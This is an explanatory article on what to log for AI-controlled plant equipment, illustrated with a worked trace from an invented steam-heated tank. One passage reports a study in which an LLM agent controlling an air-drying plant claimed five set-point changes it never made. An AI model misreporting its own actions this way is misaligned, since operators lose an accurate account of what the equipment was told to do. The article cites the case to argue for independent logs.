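# Operating records for AI-controlled equipment: what to log, how to find faults, and how to revise limits and procedures

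## What are operating records for AI-controlled equipment?

An operating record for AI-controlled equipment is a time-ordered log of what an AI system read from the equipment, what it commanded, what the equipment then did, and when a person or a separate safety system stepped in. It also includes the context needed to interpret those entries, such as which version of the AI was running. Operators of factories, power stations and large buildings have logged their machinery for decades. Operating records for AI are newer, and they exist because AI software now makes some of the decisions in those places, and engineers cannot work out its behaviour from the older logs.

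### The control loop

Most automatic equipment runs on a control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that run physical processes, describes the parts. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command to change the process, such as heating a liquid, cooling a building or drying air. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the loop repeats. Loops can also be nested, with a slow outer loop choosing the set point for a fast inner one. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

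Suppose a tank of liquid is heated by steam. A thermometer is the sensor, the steam valve is the actuator, and an AI is the controller. Every 10 seconds, the AI reads the temperature and sends two commands, a temperature set point and a steam valve position. The highest set point it may choose is 80 °C. This is its operating limit, the boundary within which it is permitted to run the equipment. If the temperature reaches the alarm limit of 85 °C, an alarm signals that a person must act. At 90 °C, a trip, which is an automatic shutdown, cuts off the steam. In a fault, the tank heats by 1 °C a minute.

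With those numbers, a fault that starts at 80 °C takes five minutes to reach the alarm, and in that time the AI sends 30 pairs of commands. The operator then has five more minutes before the trip, during which the AI sends another 30 pairs. The temperature rises by only a sixth of a degree between pairs, so no single step looks worrying.

A safety instrumented system outside the control loop performs the trip. NIST describes it as a set of sensors, logic and actuators meant to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls cannot also disable the protection. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, but older ones typically had no connection. This separation makes record-keeping harder because the trip and the commands that led up to it can end up in different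 logs, under different clocks.

### Where the AI enters

A learned controller is a model that has learned, from data or from practice in a simulator, which command to send in each state. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the software receives a score for the result of each command and shifts towards commands that score well. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel air conditioning. Every five minutes it takes 21 numbers about each cooling unit, including temperatures, humidity and its own recent commands, and returns a position between 0 and 100% for the chilled-water valve. So far it has run only in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and the system logs its commands but does not carry them out. The invented tank's 10-second cycle is much shorter, but computation is fast enough for it. Ali and colleagues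 measured a round trip of under 0.2 seconds for a decision covering 95 units.

Other learned controllers adjust the targets of existing automation, which still operates the valves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises live experiments with such controllers on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the AI sent set points and on-off commands every five minutes and retrained daily. Learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia also work through the existing control system, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*.

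Another kind of controller is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text in reply to text. The agent can also call tools, small programs that fetch a reading, search a manual or write a new set point. It works from a goal stated in ordinary words. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave such agents control of set points on a working air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. In one task, the agent had to look up readings, decide on a change and request it to raise the temperature of a test chamber by 0.6 °C. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a setup closer to the invented tank, in which LLM agents set the power of two heaters on a small physical rig.

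The case for putting LLMs in this position is still weak. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026, and found none that reported sustained operational use. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

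Many industrial AI systems don't control equipment directly. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that models at Evonik's chemical sites in Marl and Antwerp recommend operating conditions, which operators review before adjusting anything. An investigator there can ask the operator why a set point changed, but when AI changes set points without an operator, the explanation has to come from a log.

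### The logs a plant already keeps

Plants already keep many logs. The main one is the historian, a database of time-stamped measurements and events. The plant Joo and Kim describe stores every measured point at a nominal interval of 15 seconds, and its operators also keep a journal of incidents, investigations and corrections. The journal and the plant's other documents total about 1.5 million characters. Neubauer and colleagues also list work orders and maintenance logs, and they say building data is hard to use even for ordinary diagnosis because measured points have cryptic names that differ between vendors.

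Suppose the invented tank has tripped. Its existing logs would hold roughly this:

| Log | Contents after the trip of the invented tank |
|---|---|
| Historian | Temperature rising from 80 to 90 °C over ten minutes, and the steam valve's position if the valve reports one |
| Alarm log | The alarm at 85 °C, and the time at which the operator acknowledged it |
| Maintenance log | A technician's inspection of the valve and thermometer, and any part replaced |
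| Operator's shift log | A note of what the operator saw and did |

Suppose the historian also stores the valve command, which stayed at 60% throughout. The engineer now knows that the steam stayed on while the tank overheated, but not why. The AI may have been receiving a frozen reading of 79 °C. It may have been a new version, installed that morning. Or it may have commanded the valve to close, and other software blocked the command.

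Plants managed without such details because a conventional controller leaves little to find out. Ali and colleagues note that building systems drive the chilled-water valve with a proportional-integral loop that engineers tune once, at commissioning. Its command follows from a short formula:

command = *K*ₚ × error + *K*ᵢ × accumulated error

The error is the difference between the set point and the measurement, and the two *K*s are the tuning constants. Anyone with the logged temperatures, the set point, the constants and the starting value of the accumulated error can calculate approximately what the controller sent. But a learned model has thousands of constants or more, and they can change from one day to the next.

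### What those logs miss about an AI

A state reading is a measured value as the AI received it, which may differ from the historian's value for the same moment. If the historian samples the example tank every 15 seconds while the AI acts every 10, a third of the AI's commands (2,880 of 8,640 a day) never appear in the database. A historian that stores every change would capture those commands, but it could still miss input values that software filled in or altered after the sensor reading. In the forecasting model that Ali and colleagues run beside their controller, software fills in a missing sensor value from the same unit's readings at that time of day over recent days, and it clips temperatures to a plausible range.

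A language-model agent's inputs include text, which affects its decisions. Joo and Kim placed about 45,000 characters of knowledge about the plant in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In tests on recorded plant data, this raised the share of trials in which the models avoided the most tempting mistake from about 60% to 80%. For an investigator, two agents with identical temperature readings but different prompts are therefore different controllers. A historian designed for numerical data has no obvious place to store prompts.

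Historian data also lacks a record of which version of the controller issued each command. In Ali and colleagues' design, a learning program starts at 02:00 each night and makes up to 10,000 updates to the controller using the building's recorded data. An evaluator scores the result, and a file swap then puts the new version into service between decisions. A week of historian data could therefore contain commands from seven versions, with no record of when each took over. This is easy to fix in this design because the software already reports which file is in use, so someone only has to store that file name with each command.

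The AI's own choice is the hardest thing to recover afterwards, because careful designs put fixed code between the AI and the equipment, and that code can change its commands. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an occupied house where learned controllers set the thermostat and a separate layer blocked any set point below 17 °C. Ali and colleagues instead limit how far a valve can move in each cycle, to at most 10 percentage points from the last executed command. If the last command was 40% and the AI proposes 75%, the valve receives 50%. The historian stores the 50%, not the 75% that the AI proposed.

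A chart of set points shows even less about refused commands, because they never move a set point. The safety layer in Joo and Kim's plant checks each request against a list of permitted set points, a range, recent manual changes and limits on how far and how fast a value may move. In 14 live runs it received 61 commands and refused 25. Those 25 would not appear in the chart, although they are the best evidence of what the agents would have done without the layer. Similarly, the heater rig's agents revise a proposed power setting several times before the plant receives one, so a record of the settings received would omit the earlier proposals.

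An investigator can't count on recovering a choice missing from the records by giving the model the same input again. CISA points out that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, so the same input can produce a different response.

An agent's own account of what it did is not a reliable record. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its responses reported five set-point changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Responses in at least four of the 14 runs reported changes that never happened. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should remain the record of what was done. One plant and 14 runs are weak evidence of how often other agents would do this, but the conclusion does not depend on the rate, because a log that the agent writes about itself cannot serve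 as a check on the agent.

Status labels can also be unreliable. In tests of the hotel system, 78 of 104 units showed an active status while the software was sending them no commands. A chart of a set point also doesn't show who changed it. In one real incident at Joo and Kim's plant, a sweep of set-point changes came from outside the agent's server. CISA therefore advises operators to log the AI under its own identity, separate from those of users and ordinary machines.

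Much of an operating record can be historian data, and keeping the record doesn't require a second database. This works as long as someone joins the historian data to the AI's readings, its version, the commands it proposed, and the response of any person or system between the AI and the equipment.

### What the records are for

The most immediate use of these records is finding faults. An engineer reads the trace of an episode, meaning its linked records from the first reading to the final outcome, to find where things went wrong. In the hypothetical tank, the fault could be in the thermometer, the AI, the code that limits the AI's commands, or the valve. Each needs a different repair, and replacing the valve won't help if the thermometer is at fault.

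Auditors use operating records to check whether the AI stayed within its permissions and whether people stepped in when they should have. They were often not there and have no reason to rely on the plant's own account. CISA recommends logging AI systems' inputs, outputs and timestamps so that auditors can trace decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. This recommendation is separate from any legal duty to keep records.

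The records can also justify changes to operating limits, procedures and the responses expected of people. Suppose the hypothetical tank has run for months without trouble, and the plant wants to raise the highest permitted set point from 80 to 82 °C. A fault starting from the new limit would reach the alarm in three minutes instead of five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the temperature normally rises above its set point, how often the AI has reached its limit, and how quickly operators have responded to alarms. Most of that evidence comes from days when nothing went wrong, so a plant that saves detailed records only around alarms and trips will lack it.

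## What should each record contain?

An operating record is much easier to use if every entry of the same kind has the same fields. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, contrasts ordinary software logs, which are often free text, with audit records, which follow a fixed layout so that people can search and compare them. Suppose one part of the invented tank's software writes "valve set to 50" and another writes "steam reduced". An engineer looking for every command that was reduced would have to read the log line by line.

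Each entry also needs enough fields to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from coverage, which is whether an agent's important actions appear in the log at all. In its example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. Suppose the invented tank's AI issues 1,000 commands, the log contains 990 of them, and 495 of those entries include the value the AI proposed. Coverage is 99%, but an investigator can fully reconstruct only half of the logged commands.

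### State readings

A state reading should include a value, a unit, a source, the time of measurement, the time of receipt and a quality flag. The value should be the one the AI received. If software filled in or clipped the measurement before the AI received it, the record should also include the original.

Recording the unit with each reading helps prevent misinterpretation. If a technician fits a thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit, a tank at 80 °C produces a reading of 176, which could be mistaken for 176 °C. The source should identify the individual thermometer, since "tank temperature" is ambiguous when a tank has two. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, which they can do only if they know which sensor the AI was using.

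Each record should include both the time a reading was measured and the time the AI received it, because readings can arrive late. For example, if a fault delays a reading of 80 °C by a minute, the tank may already be at 81 °C when the reading arrives. If the record included only the time of receipt, the AI would appear to have acted on the current temperature. Recording both times also helps reveal a frozen reading. If 79 °C keeps arriving but the time of measurement has stopped advancing, the AI is receiving an old value.

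The quality flag shows whether the value is a fresh measurement, an old value repeated, a software estimate, or a number outside the sensor's range. It can reflect only the checks that someone has programmed. If the thermometer sticks at 79 °C and keeps sending new measurements of 79 °C, both timestamps will advance and the flag may still be "good". Detecting this fault would require a second thermometer or a rule about how long a temperature can plausibly stay constant.

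### Commands

The record of each command needs three values: what the AI proposed, what remained after the limit checks, and what the equipment accepted. The first two differ whenever code between the AI and the equipment changes the proposal. The third can differ from the second if the message gets lost or a technician has switched the valve to local control. Suppose the invented tank's AI proposes a valve setting of 30%, the checks change it to 50%, and the valve's controller rejects the message and stays at 60%. An engineer with only one of these numbers couldn't tell which part of the system to examine.

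The record should also identify the check that changed the command. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed log format for AI agents that use software tools, records which tool the agent proposed to use and the exact values it proposed. It also records which rules evaluated the proposal, which version of the rules applied, and whether each verdict was to allow, deny or escalate. The same fields suit a valve command, although a physical controller needs a fourth verdict, "changed", for when a check reduces a proposed value but doesn't refuse it.

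The record should include rejected commands, with the same fields as any other command but the accepted value left empty. They need a different label from failed commands, because a failure suggests broken equipment or software, while a rejection suggests a problem with the AI or the limit that stopped the command. The sample audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, marks each task as completed, failed or rejected.

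A decision to change nothing also needs an entry. If the software logs only changed values, a crashed AI and an AI that chose to leave a valve alone produce the same gap in the log.

When the software writes each entry also matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an audit trail for software agents that adds one entry before each action, another after it, and a separate entry if an error occurs. If the program crashes partway through an action, an investigator would find a record that it started but not that it finished, whereas a log written only after each action would have no record of it.

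### Outcomes

Commands and outcomes need separate fields because equipment may accept a command but not carry it out. A well-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

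The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The plant had installed the light because the relief valve had also stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not detect a repeat of that fault.

The leak lasted more than two hours. During that time, the operators cut emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 because they believed the cooling system was overfilling, and the reactor core was severely damaged. The light was only one cause. The operators also missed other signs of the leak, and the President's Commission faulted their training. But a reading of the valve's actual position would have contradicted their main assumption from the start.

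The same mistake is easy to make in software. A program can fill the outcome field by reading back the number it has just written, which only confirms that the number arrived. A tool that an LLM agent calls may return "success" once it has delivered a message, even if nothing has moved. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore reserves a field for the observable outcome, separate from the agent's interpretation of it. For the steam valve, the measurement has to come from a position sensor on the valve. If the valve has none, the field should contain "not measured" rather than a copy of the command.

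An outcome has three parts: the actuator feedback, the process response and the product result. A position sensor covers only the first. For the invented tank, the process response is the temperature, and the product result could be a laboratory test of the heated liquid. The three may arrive seconds, minutes and hours after the command, so software has to add each one to the trace as it arrives. A normal result for one part doesn't guarantee a normal result for the next. The valve may close correctly while steam leaks around it and keeps heating the tank, and the temperature may stay within its limits while the product fails its test.

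Some of the most useful outcomes to record are expected events that didn't happen. An ordinary log can't show them, because nothing triggers an entry. The software has to store an expectation with the command, such as "valve position within 2 percentage points of 50% within 5 seconds", and create an entry if it isn't met in time. Readings due every 10 seconds can have deadlines too, and so can alarms that an operator should acknowledge.

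The deadlines should be based on how long the equipment normally takes to respond. If the valve usually takes 8 seconds to move, a 5-second deadline will produce a false entry almost every time. CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and can lead to further errors. A missed deadline should therefore always create an entry, but it need not always sound an alarm.

### Interventions

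An intervention record needs to identify the person or safety system that intervened, the time, the reason, and what the AI had proposed at that moment. If the hypothetical tank trips at 90 °C, the trip needs its own intervention record, linked to the AI's last command, even though the safety system keeps a separate log.

Each record should give the name and role of every person involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which roles are accountable, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve an action, so that investigators don't have to find one decisive person afterwards. The role also shows whether the person had the authority to act, for example whether a technician who changed a set point during a repair was allowed to do so.

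If a plant requires a person to approve certain commands before the equipment receives them, *Agent Flight Recorder* adds the approver's identity, the time, and the approval request as the person saw it to the record. The wording of the request matters because an operator who approved "adjust heating" did not knowingly approve raising the set point from 80 to 82 °C, even if the command did that. The proposal also recommends a cryptographic signature, a code that ties the approver's identity to that particular action, because anyone with access to the log could type a name into a text field.

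An operator's intervention can't be interpreted without a record of what the AI proposed. If the operator closed the steam line while the AI was calling for more steam, the two disagreed. If the AI was also trying to shut off the steam, the equipment was probably at fault. A monthly count of interventions would not distinguish these two cases.

A count of interventions is also hard to interpret without the reasons for them. Suppose operators took over from the tank's AI 12 times in a month, 10 times to clean the tank and twice because the temperature looked wrong. Only the last two are evidence about the AI's performance. A short list of standard reasons makes it possible to count interventions by reason, and a sentence in the operator's own words covers whatever the list leaves out.

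Even a good reason field won't replace an interview. A log can show that an operator waited two minutes after an alarm, but usually not that she was dealing with a different alarm across the room. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot, with volunteers playing the wearer, witnesses and investigators. The investigators interviewed the people involved and then considered their testimony alongside the robot's recorded data. A staged accident is limited evidence of how a real investigation would go, but the procedure makes sense for a plant too.

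### Shared context and links

All four kinds of record need some of the same context. Much of it appears in the requirements that Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, set out for making AI agents auditable. Their list includes traceable tool use, versioned policies, documented updates to an agent's memory or knowledge, and ways for people to override it. For equipment, the context consists of:

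- **Versions.** The model and the software around it each need a version number, because a change in the checking code can alter the commands as much as a new model can. An agent that stores notes for later use can also change its behaviour with no new version of anything, so the record needs the state of its memory too.
- **Limits in force.** If a plant raised its highest permitted set point from 80 to 82 °C in June, a command of 81 °C was a violation in May and acceptable in July. An auditor with only the current limit would misjudge the May command.
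- **Operating mode.** The equipment may be under automatic or manual control, starting up, or in cleaning. The AI may also be in shadow mode, in which its commands should have no outcome at all.
- **Permissions.** The record should list what the AI was allowed to change, and who gave it that permission.

*Agent Flight Recorder* adds the environment where the action took place, such as development or live operation. Without this field, someone could mistake a command to a simulated tank for a command to the real one.

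The software can save all this in one context record whenever something changes, and each later entry can refer to that record instead of repeating it. Entries can refer to long texts in a similar way. *Agent Flight Recorder* identifies the documents an agent used by their hashes, short codes calculated from a document's contents that change if the contents do. Suppose an LLM agent controlled the invented tank with a 45,000-character prompt, about as much plant knowledge as the agents at the Korean air-drying plant had. Saving the prompt with each of the day's 8,640 readings would take 389 million characters. Saving a 64-character hash with each reading would take about 550,000, plus one copy of the prompt, which is essential because nobody can recover the text from its hash.

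Identifiers connect the entries. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has one identifier for the whole job, one for each task within the job, and one for the task that requested that task. Similarly, every entry in the operating record has its own number, the number of the job it belongs to, and the number of the entry it follows from. An engineer can start from a rejected batch and work backwards to the command, the reading that led to it, and the version of the AI that was running.

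Matching entries by time is a poor substitute for linking them with identifiers, because the invented tank's AI sends two commands in each cycle and the temperature responds to them over several minutes. Identifiers solve only part of this problem. The software can record exactly which reading the AI used for a command and which command a valve was carrying out, but the temperature at 10:05 depends on dozens of earlier commands, the flow of liquid and the weather. A link from one command to the temperature is therefore an engineer's judgement about cause, and the record should distinguish it from the links that software can make with certainty.

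Each record should also identify the AI. The separate AI identity that CISA recommends may not be enough, because a plant may run several copies of the same AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for an identifier for each copy, so that an investigator can tell which one took an action.

### A trace from the invented tank

The tank and the following trace are invented. The tank has been warming up with its steam valve at 60% and has just reached its set point of 80 °C when the valve sticks. The checking code limits each cycle's valve command to within 10 percentage points of the last value the valve accepted.

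| Entry | Time | Contents | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 10:00:00 | AI version 14, checking code version 3; highest set point 80 °C; automatic mode; AI may change the set point and the valve | Start of trace |
| Reading 1 | 10:00:00 | 80.0 °C from thermometer 1; received 0.4 seconds after measurement; quality good | Context A |
| Set point 1 | 10:00:01 | AI proposed 82 °C; limit check refused it; set point stayed at 80 °C | Reading 1 |
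| Valve 1 | 10:00:01 | AI proposed 60%; checks left it at 60%; valve accepted 60% | Reading 1 |
| Outcome 1 | 10:00:06 | Valve position 60% | Valve 1 |
| Reading 2 | 10:00:10 | 80.2 °C from thermometer 1; received 0.4 seconds after measurement; quality good | Context A |
| Set point 2 | 10:00:11 | AI proposed 80 °C; checks left it at 80 °C; controller accepted 80 °C | Reading 2 |
| Valve 2 | 10:00:11 | AI proposed 30%; checks changed it to 50%; valve accepted 50% | Reading 2 |
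| Outcome 2 | 10:00:16 | Expected event missing: position should have reached 50% within 5 seconds but was still 60% | Valve 2 |
| Cycles 3 to 30 (condensed) | 10:00:20 to 10:04:50 | Temperature rose from 80.3 to 84.8 °C; accepted valve command fell to 0% by 10:01:01; position stayed at 60% | Each cycle's reading |
| Cycle 31 (condensed) | 10:05:00 | 85.0 °C; alarm sounded, and the operator acknowledged it at 10:05:30; valve command 0%, position 60% | Reading 31 |
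| Cycles 32 to 42 (condensed) | 10:05:10 to 10:06:50 | Temperature rose from 85.2 to 86.8 °C; valve command 0%, position 60% | Each cycle's reading |
| Intervention 1 | 10:07:00 | Shift operator closed the hand valve on the steam line; AI's latest proposal was 0%; reason: "control valve not closing" | Valve 42 |
| Context B | 10:07:00 | Manual mode; AI may no longer change the set point or the valve | Intervention 1 |
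| Outcome 3 | 10:12:00 | Temperature 84.0 °C and falling; no trip | Intervention 1 |
| Outcome 4 | 14:30:00 | Laboratory rejected the batch because it had overheated | Whole trace |

The full record would have a separate entry for each cycle that the table condenses. The most useful entry is Outcome 2, which appeared at 10:00:16, 4 minutes and 44 seconds before the alarm, when the tank was only a fraction of a degree above its set point. If the software had also sent this entry to the operator, she could have closed the hand valve before the batch overheated.

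If the plant had stored only the accepted valve commands, its chart would show the steam falling to zero within about a minute while the tank kept heating, and an engineer might suspect the thermometer. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had the same defect, because it showed the command sent to a relief valve rather than the valve's actual position.

The trace also prevents two wrong conclusions about the AI. The operator took control from it, but both were trying to shut off the steam, so the intervention isn't evidence that the AI made a bad decision. The AI also requested 82 °C just before the tank overheated, but the checks rejected the request, so the request didn't contribute to the overheating. It is still relevant to whether this AI should have a higher limit.

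### How existing proposals compare

The logging advice from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary and fairly general. They recommend that operators list their AI components and any other components that rely on them, then log the inputs and outputs of both. A broad reading of this covers the steam valve, whose input is the command and whose output is its position. But the guidance doesn't specify fields for a controller. Its worked example of an audit trail is for a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. That system sends no commands, so its log doesn't need a value after limit checks or a valve position.

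*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a flight recorder for robots, called an "ethical black box". It would continuously store a robot's sensor data and internal status so that investigators could work out how and why the robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The 2017 proposal is older than formal standards for AI logs such as ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft prEN 18229-1.

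The draft has separate fields for the position a motor should reach and the position it reached, a separation missing at Three Mile Island. It also has fields for sensor values, text commands from users, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. Because the robot's clock may differ from the recorder's, each entry includes both times. Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. The draft also requires contact details for the person responsible for the robot, which a plant could usefully include in its own records.

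However, most of the operational fields are optional, including the commanded and actual motor positions. In the draft's example, a two-wheeled robot turns to avoid an obstacle, and the entry gives the actual angle of each wheel but not the commanded angle. An investigator could see that the wheels turned but not whether they turned as far as they should have. Finding a stuck part requires both the command and the actual position, and the operators at Three Mile Island had only the command.

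The draft also has no standard field for the quality of a reading, the limits in force, or a link between a decision and the readings behind it. Manufacturers could put these in the fields the draft leaves for their own use, but they would probably do so in different ways. The robot's version number is optional too, and the recorder holds only one entry of general information about the robot. That may suit a robot whose software rarely changes, but not the hotel controller that updates itself every night, because the recorder would have no standard place for the earlier versions.

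The largest difference is how long the data is kept. When the ethical black box is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares this with aircraft recorders, which typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders, which may keep as little as 30 seconds. These periods are reasonable for investigating a crash, but 30 seconds would cover only three of the invented tank's control cycles, and even 25 hours would be too short for deciding whether months of experience justify a higher set point. Saving storage is a weak reason to discard older entries, because with four entries per cycle and 500 characters per entry, the tank would produce only about 17 megabytes a day, or 6.3 gigabytes a year.

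Work on software agents has different gaps. An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents treats auditability as a basic principle and recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, the tools it calls and the values it sends them, its outputs, and the outcomes. It also recommends logging the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it looked up affected its decisions. The ethical black box includes only a short, optional reason, and *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning.

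For an LLM that controls equipment, the rejected plans are worth keeping, although the LLM's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its command. The Singapore list is weaker on physical results because it has only one general entry for outcomes. That is enough for an agent that edits files, but it doesn't provide separate fields for the command a valve accepted, the valve's position, and the temperature. A plant that uses such an agent would have to take these fields from the robot proposal and the reasoning fields from the Singapore list.

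The Singapore report also divides responsibility for logging. Developers build the logging, the organisations that use the agent configure it for their own setting, and where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system keeps their logs connected. A plant needs the same kind of agreement with its suppliers. For the invented tank, the AI's supplier might hold the proposed commands while the plant holds the valve positions, so someone would need to be responsible for joining the two into a complete trace.

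## How are the records kept complete, correctly timed and unaltered?

A supplier's records and a plant's records form a reliable trace together only if neither has gaps, their clocks are synchronized, and nobody has altered an entry. Most problems have ordinary causes, such as a full buffer or a slow clock. Deliberate changes become a concern when people disagree about who or what caused a fault.

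### How data go missing

The simplest way to lose data is to sample too slowly. If the historian samples the example tank's valve position every 15 seconds and the valve sticks for 6 seconds, the historian has only a 40% chance of taking a sample while it is stuck. Slow sampling can also hide a repeating fault completely. If the valve swings from 40% to 60% and back every 15 seconds, every sample records the same position, and the chart shows a steady valve. Detecting a regular swing takes more than two samples per full cycle, and showing its shape takes many more.

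Compression causes a less obvious loss, because many historians save space by storing a measurement only if it differs enough from the last stored one. If the threshold is 0.5 °C, and a tank stays at 80.0 °C from 09:00 to 10:00 and then heats by 1 °C a minute, the historian stores 80.0 °C at 09:00 and nothing more until 80.5 °C at 10:00:30. A chart that joins the two points with a straight line shows the tank warming slowly for an hour, when it warmed in 30 seconds. Some historians also store the last reading before each change, which corrects the chart, but they still discard every variation below the threshold.

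The readings the AI received should not be compressed this way, because a difference of 0.1 °C can change the command it sends. Lossless compression is safe because it restores the original data exactly.

Data can also disappear on the way to the archive. When the network fails, a recorder keeps new entries in a temporary store, called a buffer, and sends them later. At the rate worked out earlier, the tank produces about 0.72 megabytes of entries an hour, so a 1-megabyte buffer lasts 83 minutes. In a three-hour network failure, the recorder would lose more than half the entries, either from the start of the failure if it overwrites the oldest ones or from the end if it discards new ones. A 1-gigabyte buffer would last about 58 days, so a plant has little reason to accept either loss.

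Entry numbers make gaps visible if the software assigns them before the entries go into the buffer. An archive that holds entries 501, 502 and 505 is missing 503 and 504. The archive should then include an entry for the gap, with its start, end and, if known, cause.

Investigators also shouldn't treat a gap in the records as evidence that nothing happened. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which an agent sends an email that requires a person's approval, but a storage migration has destroyed the approval log for that hour. Zhao judges the case "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Similarly, if the tank's intervention log is missing from 10:00 to 11:00, an auditor can't conclude that the operator ignored the alarm.

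### Recording a command before sending it

A crash can cause a gap at the worst possible moment. The two-entry audit trail described earlier, with one entry before each action and one after, guards against this only if the first entry is in permanent storage before the command leaves. An entry that exists only in the computer's memory disappears in the crash. For the tank, the order would be:

1. The AI proposes a valve setting of 30%, and the checks change it to 50%.
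2. The recorder saves both values, marks the outcome as pending, and confirms that the entry is on disk.
3. The software sends 50% to the valve.
4. The recorder saves the valve's reply, and later its measured position.

The table shows what an engineer would find after a crash at different moments.

| Moment of the crash | Log written before and after sending | Log written only after the reply |
|---|---|---|
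| Entry saved, command not yet sent | Unfinished entry | No entry |
| Command sent, reply not yet saved | Unfinished entry | No entry |
| Reply saved | Entry with a reply | Entry with a reply |

The first two crashes leave the same unfinished entry, so the entry shows only that the command may have reached the valve. To find out whether it did, the engineer needs the last command stored in the valve's controller. The software should read that stored command when it restarts, before it sends anything new, and add it to the trace.

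Under this rule, the AI cannot send commands when the recorder cannot save entries, so the plant has to decide in advance what happens then. If the tank has a conventional controller, switching to it is better than letting the AI continue unrecorded, although this means a recorder failure could interrupt production. The safety system that trips the tank should never wait for the recorder.

### How much to record

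Ordinary measurements are cheap to store even at a plant much larger than the invented tank. Suppose it has 2,000 signals and records each one every second, using 16 bytes for the time and the value:

2,000 signals × 86,400 seconds × 16 bytes = 2,764,800,000 bytes a day

That is about 2.8 gigabytes a day, or 1 terabyte a year. Also storing the time of receipt, which takes 8 bytes, raises the daily total to about 4.1 gigabytes.

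A video camera that produces 5 megabits a second adds 54 gigabytes a day, nearly 20 times as much as all 2,000 signals. Sampling those signals 100 times a second instead of once would increase their storage to about 276 gigabytes a day.

The case for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which data an investigator will need. A slow change, such as a valve that takes slightly longer to close each week, may never set off an alarm. Continuous records also cover normal days, which investigators need to tell whether a pattern found before a fault is unusual.

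The alternative is to save data only around events. The recorder continuously overwrites a short buffer. When a trigger such as an alarm occurs, it saves the buffer and keeps recording for a set time. For the camera, saving 10 minutes before each event and 20 minutes after would take about 1.1 gigabytes per event. Two events a week would need 2.3 gigabytes, compared with 378 gigabytes for a week of continuous video. Saving less video also reduces the amount of staff footage kept and the amount investigators have to search.

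This approach fails when the trigger comes too late or not at all. In the invented trace, the valve stuck at 10:00 and the alarm sounded at 10:05. A two-minute buffer would have started at 10:03 and missed the beginning of the fault. If the missing valve movement at 10:00:16 had also been a trigger, the same buffer would have been enough, but someone would have had to anticipate that fault to set the trigger.

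A plant should therefore record ordinary measurements, commands and interventions continuously, and use triggers to record video and very fast signals. It should also save some video at random times so that investigators can compare a fault with normal operation. How long to keep these records depends partly on the law.

### Keeping the clocks in step

Even complete records can be misleading if their timestamps come from clocks that show different times. Suppose the invented tank has a high-pressure alarm on its steam line, and the AI also receives the pressure reading. The alarm system's clock is correct, but the AI's clock is 3 seconds slow.

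| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure alarm sounds | 10:05:00 | 10:05:00 |
| AI reduces the valve from 60% to 50% | 10:05:02 | 10:04:59 |

The pressure rose first and the AI responded by partly closing the valve, but in the combined log the AI's action appears a second before the alarm. Partly closing a valve can raise the pressure in the pipe behind it, so an engineer could easily blame the AI when the fault was in the boiler.

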